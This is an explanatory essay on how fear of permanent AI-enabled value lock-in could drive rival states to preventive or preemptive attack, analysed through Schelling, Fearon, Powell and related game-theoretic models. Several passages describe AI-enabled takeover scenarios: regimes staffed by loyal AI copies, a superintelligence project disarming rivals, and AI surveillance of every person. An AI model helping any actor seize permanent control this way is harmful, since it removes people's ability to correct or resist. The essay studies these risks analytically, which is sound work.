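# Preventive action and the security dilemma among rivals who fear permanent value lock-in

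## What permanent value lock-in is and why a rival would fear it

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs an actor's domain, or the whole world, and those who disagree can no longer change it. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future discuss it mostly in connection with advanced AI, because some of them expect AI to let a government or company fix its values permanently. Much of the recent writing comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If the first actor to entrench its values wins forever, every rival has a reason to stop that actor or entrench its own values first, even before anyone has done anything hostile.

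Suppose two actors, A and B, hold different values about, for example, religion or how much a state may ask of its citizens. They trade and quarrel, neither expects to convert the other, and both can live with that. Then each learns that the other may soon be able to make its values permanent. Neither side's values or armies have changed, but each now has more to lose if the other wins.

Suppose B loses a struggle with A, and each later generation has a one-in-ten chance of undoing the result. The chance that the defeat still stands is about 35 per cent after ten generations (0.9¹⁰) and about half of one per cent after fifty. Under lock-in, the chance of undoing the result is zero in every generation, so the defeat lasts as long as there is anyone to suffer it. B might therefore sensibly accept a considerable risk of an ordinary defeat to avoid a war, but refuse the same risk of a permanent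 one.

The philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the fullest study of the subject, because it leaves open for whom change is impossible. They define global value lock-in through probabilities. Before a certain time, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he concedes that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other events with very long-lasting consequences. He prefers it because he considers rulers who could change their minds but never will to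 be a central case of lock-in. B would agree, because whether A's rulers could relent makes no difference to B if B has no say in it.

### Dominance without permanence

Conquest is not lock-in, because it can be reversed. Poland's neighbours partitioned the last of its territory in 1795, but a Polish state returned in 1918. Hegemony, in which one power dominates others that still govern themselves, can also fade, and a hegemon can change its own institutions and beliefs while it remains dominant.

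In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, and its voters could revise its values at every election. Bostrom's only claim about a singleton's duration is that it "might be perpetually stable".

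Decisive strategic advantage comes closer to lock-in. It means one actor is superior enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position, though definitions differ on whether the actor must be able to keep it. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* requires only enough superiority for complete world domination, while *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, also requires the ability to sustain the position indefinitely. Even under the stricter definition, the advantage belongs to an actor whose values may change. A could win such an advantage and then hand power back or adopt B's values. Lock-in begins when such changes are no longer a realistic possibility.

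MacAskill thinks a single country could also lock in its own constitution in this way without dominating anyone, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. If A does this at home, B keeps its own way of life but loses the hope that A will reform or that A's next leader will be easier to deal with. If A locks in its values for everyone, B loses its way of life too.

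B may find it hard to tell from the outside which of these A is preparing, because a force of perfectly loyal machines that keeps order at home is also an army. A might not need to use that army. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill points out that a country with a temporary technological lead could outgrow other countries by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system, which offer perhaps a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth.

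### How advanced AI could make values last

Scriptures and constitutions reach later generations as text, which records rather little of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology raises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could record much more. Founders could discuss hard cases with such a system, and their successors could question it later.

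Digital records also need not decay. Suppose each binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in each copy of a file, independently of the other copies, and a computer restores the digit by majority vote. With three copies the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five about once in 100,000. Computer hardware can correct its own errors in a similar way with a tolerable number of extra steps, since a calculation of w steps then needs roughly w log w. A single fire could destroy all the copies if they were stored together, so the institution keeps them on several continents, where only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

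An institution that perfectly preserves its goal must still apply it to situations its founders never imagined. MacAskill suggests reloading the original AI from time to time to check its successors, which he compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several fresh copies, giving each the relevant information in a different order, and having them debate the question. If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution can choose a safe, second-best option and avoid the question from then on. In the extreme case, it could forbid philosophy or halt technical progress altogether.

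Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and coups tend to succeed when the security forces join in or stand aside. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Elsewhere, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate his own personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it, which would not age and would have no reason to defect.

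Finnveden and colleagues address threats from outsiders by assuming an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping into unclaimed space. With more loyal AI systems than there are people, it could in principle assign one to watch each person, though the three authors think far less surveillance would be enough. Their case for permanence therefore assumes that B has already lost. It supports B's fear only if A can gain that dominance, which is a separate and disputed claim.

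However, A does not need everything that permanence requires at the start. MacAskill describes a government that makes itself secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, B's last chance to stop A may come well before A has the technology for permanence.

### The dispute over whether permanence is possible

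Proponents of the lock-in argument are more cautious than their conclusion suggests. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are confident that values could be stored and a dominant institution defended, but less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. He then named lock-in as a weak point of his own series in *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

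The natural worry about any scheme of stored goals is that the goals will drift. Human values seem to be spread across many habits of thought, so learning new facts can shift them, and an AGI's values may work the same way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the new contexts that advanced AI itself creates. That is a strong reason to doubt that a locked-in regime would serve its founders' values well. B would still have reason to fear such a regime, because it could apply those values badly and still shut out everyone who disagrees.

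A state that stops inventing to keep its values from drifting is safe only if nobody else is inventing. Lock-in by stagnation is therefore an option for a world government, but it looks very risky for one power among several.

Succession struggles are another way for a regime to lose its values. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who judged succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, and longer lives alone would do little to lock in a regime's values. Lock-in would depend mostly on loyal AI enforcers. Someone must also decide who commands them, and A's factions could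 destroy each other fighting over that before any values become permanent.

The most damaging objection to the argument is that rivals may catch up, because the rest of the argument assumes dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In contrast, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to reach superintelligence might disarm every other military power without bloodshed and sabotage its competitors, though it calls this speculative. Nobody has evidence that would settle the matter, which depends on how quickly AI would improve itself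 and how much of that improvement would stay with one project.

One objection to permanent lock-in is that even powerful regimes have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies brought it down. MacAskill answers that past instability doesn't rule out later permanence, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues trace past collapses to causes that AGI might remove, such as foreign invasion, the death of leaders and disloyal supporters. These replies make the historical record weak evidence against permanence, but they are not evidence for it, and Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that their list of causes is complete.

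B can become afraid without resolving any of this. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will provide a decisive advantage, but they argue that the mere perception of a severe enough threat could raise the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States. They note that uncertainty can also calm a rival, because a government that expects to catch up in ten years needs reassurance only for those ten years.

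### Several centres of power or one protector

Some people fear lock-in by anyone, including their own side. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that every generation has had confident designers of a perfect society, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. He would rather keep a wide range of futures open while people continue to debate what a good one is. According to the summary of his 2026 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, locking in today's best guesses risks making mistakes permanent before anyone can see them.

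One way to keep the future open might be to give a single protector enough power to prevent anyone else's lock-in. This proposal has some merit. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection, and Bostrom lists avoiding arms races as one advantage of a singleton.

But everyone would then depend on the protector staying open-minded. Bostrom notes that when several states compete, a badly run one may fall behind, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better-run neighbor. A bad singleton faces none of these correctives. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on having to answer one's opponents, which a ruler without rivals never has to do. For related reasons, *AGI and World Government* favors having several governments share control of the first AGI project, so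 that if one turns authoritarian the others can resist it.

People who want the debate to continue therefore have good reason to favour a balance of power, in which no actor can dominate the others, alone or with its allies. But the members of such a balance are in the position of A and B. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of a takeover through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each actor's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. *AGI and World Government* predicts that countries outside a leading project would become more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. Does fear of lock-in therefore destabilise the balance that is meant to prevent it?

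The answer depends partly on why one of them would attack, and everyday speech tends to blur two reasons. Preemption is striking because one believes that the rival is about to strike, as when a boy sees his younger brother raise a snowball and throws first. Preventive action is acting now, by force or sabotage, because one expects the rival to be stronger later. The boy would be acting preventively if his brother wasn't about to throw anything, but he started a fight anyway because his brother will be bigger than him by next winter.

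If B sabotages A's AI programme two years before A could finish it, B is acting preventively, whether or not A planned an attack. If A sees the saboteurs coming and attacks them first, A is acting preemptively. B's fear of what A might do later gives A a reason to expect an attack now, and once A starts preparing to strike first, B has the same reason to expect an attack from A.

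## Attacking because the other side may attack first

Each of two rivals may attack only because it fears that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and either might fire in self-defence.

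A and B are in the same position if each could entrench its values by striking first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), written for the American research organisation RAND and reprinted as chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asks whether two players who calculate correctly could frighten each other into a war that neither wants. Schelling found that fear between such players does not feed on itself unless something else, such as nerves or a faulty warning system, links one side's fear to the other's chance of attacking. People tend to conclude that it does because they remember his example of a householder and a burglar, both armed, who might each shoot for fear that the other will.

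### The threshold between peace and certain attack

Schelling first tried to express the fears as a series of probabilities: that the other player really wants to attack, that he thinks I want to, that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. This failed because each probability had to be guessed separately, with no rule connecting one to the next.

He therefore started again with a single doubt about each player. P is the chance that a player attacks even though he would do better to hold back. He might be irrational, someone might launch his forces by mistake, or the other side might have misjudged what he wants. Both players know P for each of them, and both know what every outcome is worth:

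| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **You attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Each side has a first-mover advantage here, meaning that it does better by attacking before its rival than by attacking at the same time or later. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and -0.5 to the victim, while a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. But peace is worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but attacks if it doubts that the other will hold back.

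Suppose P is 20 per cent for both players. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 to each, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both hold back. (Schelling also counts a player's own chance of attacking by mistake, which lowers the 0.7 to 0.64 but doesn't change the choice.) If P is 80 per cent, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. At 50 per cent, the two choices are worth the same.

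Fear of the other side's fear does not raise the risk of attack here. B knows that A would attack out of fear only if P, the chance that B attacks anyway, were above 50 per cent, and both sides know that it is 20. Each side therefore still faces only the original 20 per cent chance that the other attacks anyway. The chance of attack stays at P until P passes the threshold, and then jumps to certainty.

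Both sides will attack even if P is over the threshold for only one of them. Suppose P is 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. B is the more trustworthy side, but it has the stronger reason to start the war because it has to attack in self-defence. A in its right mind would prefer to hold back if B did, but it knows that B will attack, so it attacks too.

Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the players moved in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think". However, small risks can add up. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking at each of fourteen turns, the chance that it attacks at some point is 51 per cent, and whoever moves first will attack at once. A long rivalry can therefore be unstable even if each year looks fairly safe.

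Schelling's general rule covers other payoffs too. A player should hold back as long as

P / (1 − P) < (cost of attacking wrongly) / (cost of wrongly holding back).

The left-hand side is the odds that the other player attacks. In the example, wrongly attacking a player who would have kept the peace lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Wrongly holding back lowers a player's payoff by 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, because the player suffers a surprise attack instead of attacking at the same time. The ratio of these losses is 1, so a player can hold back as long as the odds of an attack are no worse than even.

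### How nerves and false alarms let fear compound

The householder may be too frightened to calculate. If his hand shakes more as he gets more scared, the burglar can see it and has more reason to be scared. The burglar's hand then starts to shake too, and both men become more likely to fire. Fear compounds here because it changes how likely each man is to shoot, whereas a calculating player either shoots or doesn't.

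A government can behave like the nervous householder even if all its members are calm. Schelling imagines a group that votes on whether to attack, where each member would vote yes at a different level of danger. As the danger grows, more members vote to attack, and the result may depend on who is absent that day. The chance that the group attacks therefore rises gradually with the chance that the other side attacks, and the other side may be deciding in the same way.

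His main example was a warning system. Its operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and start a war. More money can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, a rule that catches more real attacks also produces more false alarms. If B starts to think an attack is more likely, it sensibly tells its operators to demand less evidence. That makes B more likely to attack by mistake, so A has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

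Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that each side's chance of attacking rises by half a percentage point whenever the other's rises by one point. An initial rise of one point on A's side then grows to about 1.3 points once both have finished adjusting. If each side responds with nine-tenths of a point, the same initial rise grows to more than five points. If each responds with more than a full point, the adjustments keep growing until the risk is high enough that attacking becomes the better choice.

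Both sides would be safer if both were slower to react. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, the game is worth (1 − P)² to each side, where P now includes false alarms. If false alarms raise P from 20 to 30 per cent, the value falls from 0.64 to 0.49. When the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately, the best bargain that treats them alike is for neither to have a warning system. This bargain would be hard to enforce because each side can see the other's radar but not how much evidence the other requires before launching.

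A government worried about lock-in would rely for warning on its spies and its analysts' estimates of the rival's progress. This evidence would be much more ambiguous than a plane on a radar screen. If B waits for proof that A is about to entrench its values, it may be too late to stop it, so B has to decide how weak a sign it will act on. A knows this, and may expect B to mistake some ordinary project for an attempt at lock-in.

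### How much suspicion a permanent loss leaves room for

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, says that if either the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear economic, technological and military subjugation. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that because the winner's monopoly could last almost forever, the logic of nuclear deterrence no longer applies and states have an incentive to preempt. The article is referring to a state that launches an unsafe AI system to get ahead of its rival, rather than one that attacks the rival. But the same argument applies to an attack, and we can use Schelling's rule to check what has to be true for it to work.

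The following numbers are only an illustration. Schelling did not write about lock-in, and nobody has measured these payoffs. Keep his values for peace, for a successful surprise and for a simultaneous attack, but let the victim of a surprise lose L instead of 0.5, because the attacker then entrenches its values for good. Attacking wrongly still costs 0.5, while wrongly holding back now costs L. B should hold back as long as its suspicion of A is below

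0.5 / (0.5 + L).

With L at 0.5, as in Schelling's example, B can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that A will attack. With L at 9.5 it can tolerate 5 per cent, and with L at 49.5 only 1 per cent, even though its opinion of A has not changed. A government would need extraordinary knowledge of its rival to be sure that the chance of an attack was below 1 per cent, especially if that chance includes accidents and a change of leader.

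A can have reason to attack even if it does not share this fear. Suppose A cares little about lock-in and could tolerate a 50 per cent risk of being attacked, while B can tolerate only 1 per cent. If both know there is a 2 per cent chance of an irrational or accidental attack by A, B will attack. A can predict this, so its best response is to attack too.

However, L matters only relative to what B would lose by attacking when the other side would not have. B might care so much about permanence that it dreads even its own victory because, as MacAskill argues, today's best guesses about values may be mistaken. Suppose B expects a successful surprise attack to lock in its own side's values, and rates that outcome at −8.5 instead of 0.5. B then loses 9.5 if it attacks needlessly. If L is also 9.5, B again tolerates a 50 per cent risk of being attacked. Lock-in therefore makes B more willing to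 attack first only if B minds the other side's lock-in much more than its own.

Many actors would feel that way, and some would feel more strongly. Suppose B thinks that locking in its own values is worth 5, while continued peace is worth 1. B then does better by attacking whether or not A attacks, so it attacks even if it is certain that A is harmless. If A feels the same, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Reassurance would be useless because neither side is attacking out of fear. This case best fits the Lowy Institute's argument, and it depends on how much the winner wants to lock in its values as well as on how long the lock-in lasts.

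Even then, Schelling points out, the value of attacking first is the prize multiplied by the chance of achieving surprise. If that chance is one in ten, a prize of 5 has an expected value of only 0.5, and the game is an assurance game again. Warning systems help by lowering the chance of surprise, despite their false alarms. With a prize of 5, peace is possible only if the victim's warning system would catch more than 80 per cent of attacks. A side that wants peace may even gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

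All of this assumes that a simultaneous attack harms neither side, which is absurd if both have nuclear weapons. If each side instead suffers a loss of W, attacking saves B only L − W, and the tolerable suspicion becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + L − W). With L at 9.5 and W at 9, it is back up to 50 per cent. If W is at least as large as L, B gains nothing by attacking when A has already decided to, and no amount of suspicion gives B a reason to strike first.

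B may still consider permanent subjection worse than a terrible war. With L at 49.5, even a loss of 40 from a simultaneous attack raises the suspicion B can tolerate without attacking only from 1 to 5 per cent. The prospect of mutual ruin reliably deters an attack only when the people deciding consider it about as bad as lock-in, or worse.

Ruin can also turn the rivalry into a game of chicken if the prize is worth more than peace. B would then prefer to attack a rival that holds back, but to hold back if the rival is going to attack. A's aggressiveness makes B more cautious, and the danger is that one side attacks because it expects the other to give way. A theoretical paper in economics, *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), finds that each side's readiness to fight encourages the other's only when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise,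 it discourages the other side. Lock-in enlarges the first-mover advantage but does not reduce the losses from war.

### Small doubts that spread

Schelling's players know everything about each other except whether the other will do something irrational or accidental. Governments know much less, and have to guess whether a rival's leaders are eager to attack, very reluctant, or somewhere in between. Several economists have since shown that with this kind of private information, even rational players can make each other more afraid.

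*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be political or moral as well as financial, but not the other's. If neither builds, each gets zero. A government that builds bears its cost, and also gets a small gain if the other doesn't build. A government that doesn't build while the other does suffers a loss, d, which is larger than anyone's cost of building. A very few governments have costs so low that they build whatever the other does.

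Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12, and the gain from building alone is 0.1. Only governments with costs below 0.1, or 1 per cent of the possible rivals, are aggressive. But a 1 per cent chance of losing 12 leads any government with a cost below about 0.22 to build as well, which raises the share of builders to 2.2 per cent. The greater danger then pushes the share up to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3. After seventeen rounds of this reasoning every government builds, though 99 per cent of them would have preferred that nobody did.

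The process continues only if there are nearly aggressive governments. If 1 per cent are aggressive and all the others have costs above 5, the aggressive ones frighten nobody else into building, and the share that builds stays at 1 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition. Let F(c) be the chance that a government's cost is no higher than c. If F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost, everyone builds, however rare the truly aggressive governments are. If the condition fails for even one cost and the gain from building alone is small enough, restraint is possible.

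This explains why a small doubt that is harmless in Schelling's model is disastrous here. His calculating players are all alike, so none of them is slightly more nervous than the rest and can pass the fear along. Lock-in can also do damage in a second way as fear spreads, because a permanent loss raises d. In the example where fear stopped at 1 per cent, raising d from 12 to 500 would make the most easily frightened of the reluctant governments start to build, and soon all the others would follow.

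Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can help, even though anyone can lie. If truly aggressive governments are rare enough, an exchange of messages can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. Fear also cannot spread if everybody knows what one of the two governments wants. However, they warn that their results on talking do not apply to the decision to start a war if the first-mover advantage is large. A government that would strike even a peaceful rival has to be deterred, and friendly messages won't do that. Talking therefore works worst when the first-mover advantage is large, which is the case that a fear of lock-in makes most likely.

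*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) reaches an even more pessimistic result while assuming less uncertainty. In its model, two groups choose in every period whether to keep the peace or attack, and each has a private and very accurate estimate of what peace is worth. If both knew the value exactly, peace could last whenever it was worth more than a successful surprise attack. The harm a surprise attack does to its victim would not matter, because neither side would expect one.

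Even tiny differences between the two groups' estimates can lead to an attack. A group whose estimate puts it right on the border between peace and attack can't tell whether the other group's estimate is slightly higher or lower than its own, so it has to treat an attack as about as likely as not. If it can't tolerate that risk, it attacks, which gives groups with slightly more hopeful estimates reason to worry too. When the groups are equally strong, peace survives only if a group loses more by attacking a peaceful rival than by holding back when the rival attacks.

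In Schelling's terms, the tolerable suspicion has to be above 50 per cent. In his own example it is exactly 50 per cent, and in the lock-in examples with L at 9.5 or 49.5 it is far lower. On this model, A and B could end up at war even if the chance of an irrational attack were almost zero. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result describes what happens as the differences between estimates approach zero, and it assumes that both sides follow the reasoning all the way through, which real cabinets probably do not. But it shows that better intelligence about the rival's circumstances would not necessarily make B safe.

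The same model helps explain why the risk of war depends on the type of weapon. Very destructive weapons tend to deter attacks because they ruin everyone regardless of who started the war, so striking first gains little. Weapons that hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker can make war more likely, even when both sides have them. A technology that lets the first mover lock in its values would be an extreme case of this second type, unless the loser could still ruin the winner.

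The effect of outside intervention also depends on whether losses last. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that if a war gets steadily worse for whoever was slow to attack, the promise of later intervention can keep the peace by making it less dangerous to hold back. After a worldwide lock-in, no outsider would be left to intervene.

They also find that unequal strength can be safer than equal strength. If one side is far stronger, striking first changes little for either side, so neither has much reason to preempt. The weaker side must still be able to deter an attack. This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes a balance of power will prevent lock-in, but it applies only if the stronger side prefers peace to victory.

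Researchers disagree about how many wars start this way. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's survey of these models, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), reports the political scientist Andrew Kydd's finding that wars between two sides who both want security are probably a small proportion of all wars, especially when information is good. Kydd's model has only one round. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the rivals meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions, such wars could remain fairly common even as mistakes became very rare. A single misreading can start a long period of conflict if neither side knows what the other thought it saw.

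In later work, Baliga and Sjostrom treat the motive for preventive action, the fear that a rival is becoming too powerful, as a separate cause of war.

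## Attacking now because the rival will be stronger later

B may have a reason to attack A even if B is certain that A does not plan to attack. If A is growing stronger, a war that B could win today may be hopeless in five years. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

A rival's growing strength does not fully explain a war. The growing rival, A, doesn't want B to attack while A is still weak, so it has good reason to offer B something in return for peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why such offers sometimes fail.

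### Why a bargain should beat a war

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and the fighting would do damage worth 10 to each side. A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so both would do better by agreeing to a division that gives A between 50 and 70. Even a government that thinks a war is worth the losses would rather get the same result without them.

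Fearon shows that such a range of bargains exists under very broad conditions. So neither the lack of a world government nor fear of a rival's weapons is enough to explain why states fight. The security dilemma explains why A and B are afraid, but not why they can't make a deal.

James Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational governments go to war when both would prefer a bargain. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. Before their war of 1904, Japan could hardly convince Russia of its strength without giving away how it planned to win. The second is a commitment problem, in which the bargain fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

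A struggle over whose values will govern the world can be explained as a commitment problem, even though nobody can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the two sides could draw lots instead of fighting, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning a war. Each would have the same chance of the prize as before, and neither would suffer the destruction. But whoever lost the draw could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

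### The promise that a stronger A would break

Suppose A offers B a generous share of everything for the next fifty years. Once A is the stronger side, it can demand new terms, and B will have to accept them because a war would be even worse. B can foresee this. A can hand over what it has today, but that may not compensate B for decades of bad terms.

The political scientist Jack Levy argues that governments start preventive wars to avoid the risk of fighting later under worse conditions. In Fearon's model, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack. This is closer to the fear of lock-in, since A might entrench its values everywhere without a war.

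B can distrust A's promises even if it has no doubts about A's character. Fearon assumes that both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the damage of war. Once A is stronger, however, it would have no reason to keep making concessions. Learning more about A may therefore make war more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it became more certain of what he wanted.

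Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Two sides divide a benefit that arrives in every period, and each can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits, though force destroys some of them. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each secure by force at time t, and let V be the value of the whole stream of benefits. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives next period. If A is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

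δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left-hand side is how much A's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus from avoiding war, which is what remains of the total after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. When A's power grows by more than this surplus, A cannot make a believable offer large enough to satisfy B.

Powell finds that preemption works in the same way. If B negotiates instead of striking first, it gives A the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power towards A. Suppose each side wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent if its rival does. If both are patient, they can't reach a stable bargain unless war would destroy at least a sixth of what they are fighting over.

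### What B would need to be offered before a lock-in

Powell did not write about lock-in, but a simplified case with invented numbers can illustrate what his condition implies for it. Let the benefit be 1 in each period and δ be 0.95, so that the whole stream is worth 20. If B fights now, it wins everything with probability p and pays a cost of c. If B waits, A locks in its values next period and leaves B a share, s, of every later benefit. The most that A can pay B today is 1, and B's later shares are worth 19s in total. B therefore fights if

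20p − c > 1 + 19s.

Suppose B's losses from fighting a war equal one period's benefit, so c is 1, and A would leave B nothing. B then fights even if its chance of winning is just over 10 per cent, because its only alternative is a single payment followed by nothing for ever.

A fairly small guaranteed share would remove this motive. With p at 20 per cent and c at 1, fighting is worth 3 to B, and a share of about 10.5 per cent makes waiting worth just as much. A should be willing to give up that much, because even if it also hands over all of today's benefit, it keeps about 17 of the 20, while a war would give it 16 on average, before subtracting its own losses. Both sides do at least as well under the bargain as in a war, and they fight only because B can't be sure that A will honour it.

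B needs a larger share if it has a better chance of winning now, and a smaller one if war would cost it more:

| B's chance of winning | Share needed if c = 1 | If c = 5 | If c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10.5% | none | none |
| 50% | 42% | 21% | none |
| 80% | 74% | 53% | 32% |

The rival most likely to attack is therefore one that could still win now but expects to have no chance later. A rival that is already far behind can be satisfied with a small share. If B cares mainly about its values, that share might be not money but a territory where people can keep living by those values, provided something stopped A from taking it back later.

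### Why permanence is the extreme case

If A's dominance lasted only ten periods and B then recovered half of every benefit, waiting would be worth about 6.7 to B instead of 1. With c still at 1, B would attack only if its chance of winning were above 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under a permanent lock-in.

If A's dominance lasted fifty periods, the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent. For a government that discounts the future at this rate, fifty periods of A's dominance are almost as frightening as permanent dominance. Permanence matters much more to a government that cares about the distant future. With δ at 0.99, the threshold is about 32 per cent for fifty periods of dominance but only 2 per cent for a permanent lock-in. A leader focused on the next election may see little difference between lock-in and a long hegemony, while a religious movement that thinks centuries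 ahead would care a great deal about the difference.

Permanence also removes the usual reason for keeping a promise, which is that the other side can retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead. After a lock-in, B likewise can never recover its losses or punish A for breaking a promise.

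Fearon notes that B would not need to attack today if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, because A would then gain nothing from its greater strength. But that threat would have no force once A had locked in its values. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies this argument to AI, where a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed. One reader replied that such an advantage would be very hard to get.

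### Slow shifts, costly wars and victories that settle little

B may have a motive to attack and still not attack. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon thinks fear of a rising rival seldom causes war alone and usually makes it more likely in combination with other causes.

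If power shifts slowly, A can more easily buy B off. Suppose B has an even chance of winning today and c is 1, so fighting is worth 9 to B. If B's chance will be 48 per cent next period, it can take a payment of 1 now and still fight then, which is worth 9.17, so it waits. If its chance will drop to 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 7.65 and B attacks. A slow enough shift could therefore keep the peace while B grew weaker, until fighting was no longer worthwhile for B and A could lock in its values unopposed. B would have received some payments, but it would still live under A's values permanently.

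Krainin (2015) finds that slow shifts in power can cause preventive wars too if they persist, sometimes after a delay. Lock-in could easily produce such a delay. If A is ten years away from lock-in and B's military prospects will remain good until the ninth year, B can accept A's payments for nine years and then attack.

A single large shift in power is more dangerous than many small ones. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which A and B bargain over land that adds to its holder's military strength. If each piece of land changes the balance only slightly, B gives up one piece after another and never fights. War becomes possible when one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes A much stronger. A lock-in that happened at a definite moment would be a large shift of this kind. Under MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", A would secure itself in stages, and B might never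 reach a point where war seemed worthwhile.

The costs of war also restrain B. In the lock-in example, if B has an even chance of winning, it has no motive to attack once the cost c reaches 9, which is nearly half of everything it could ever win. A nuclear war might well cost more than that.

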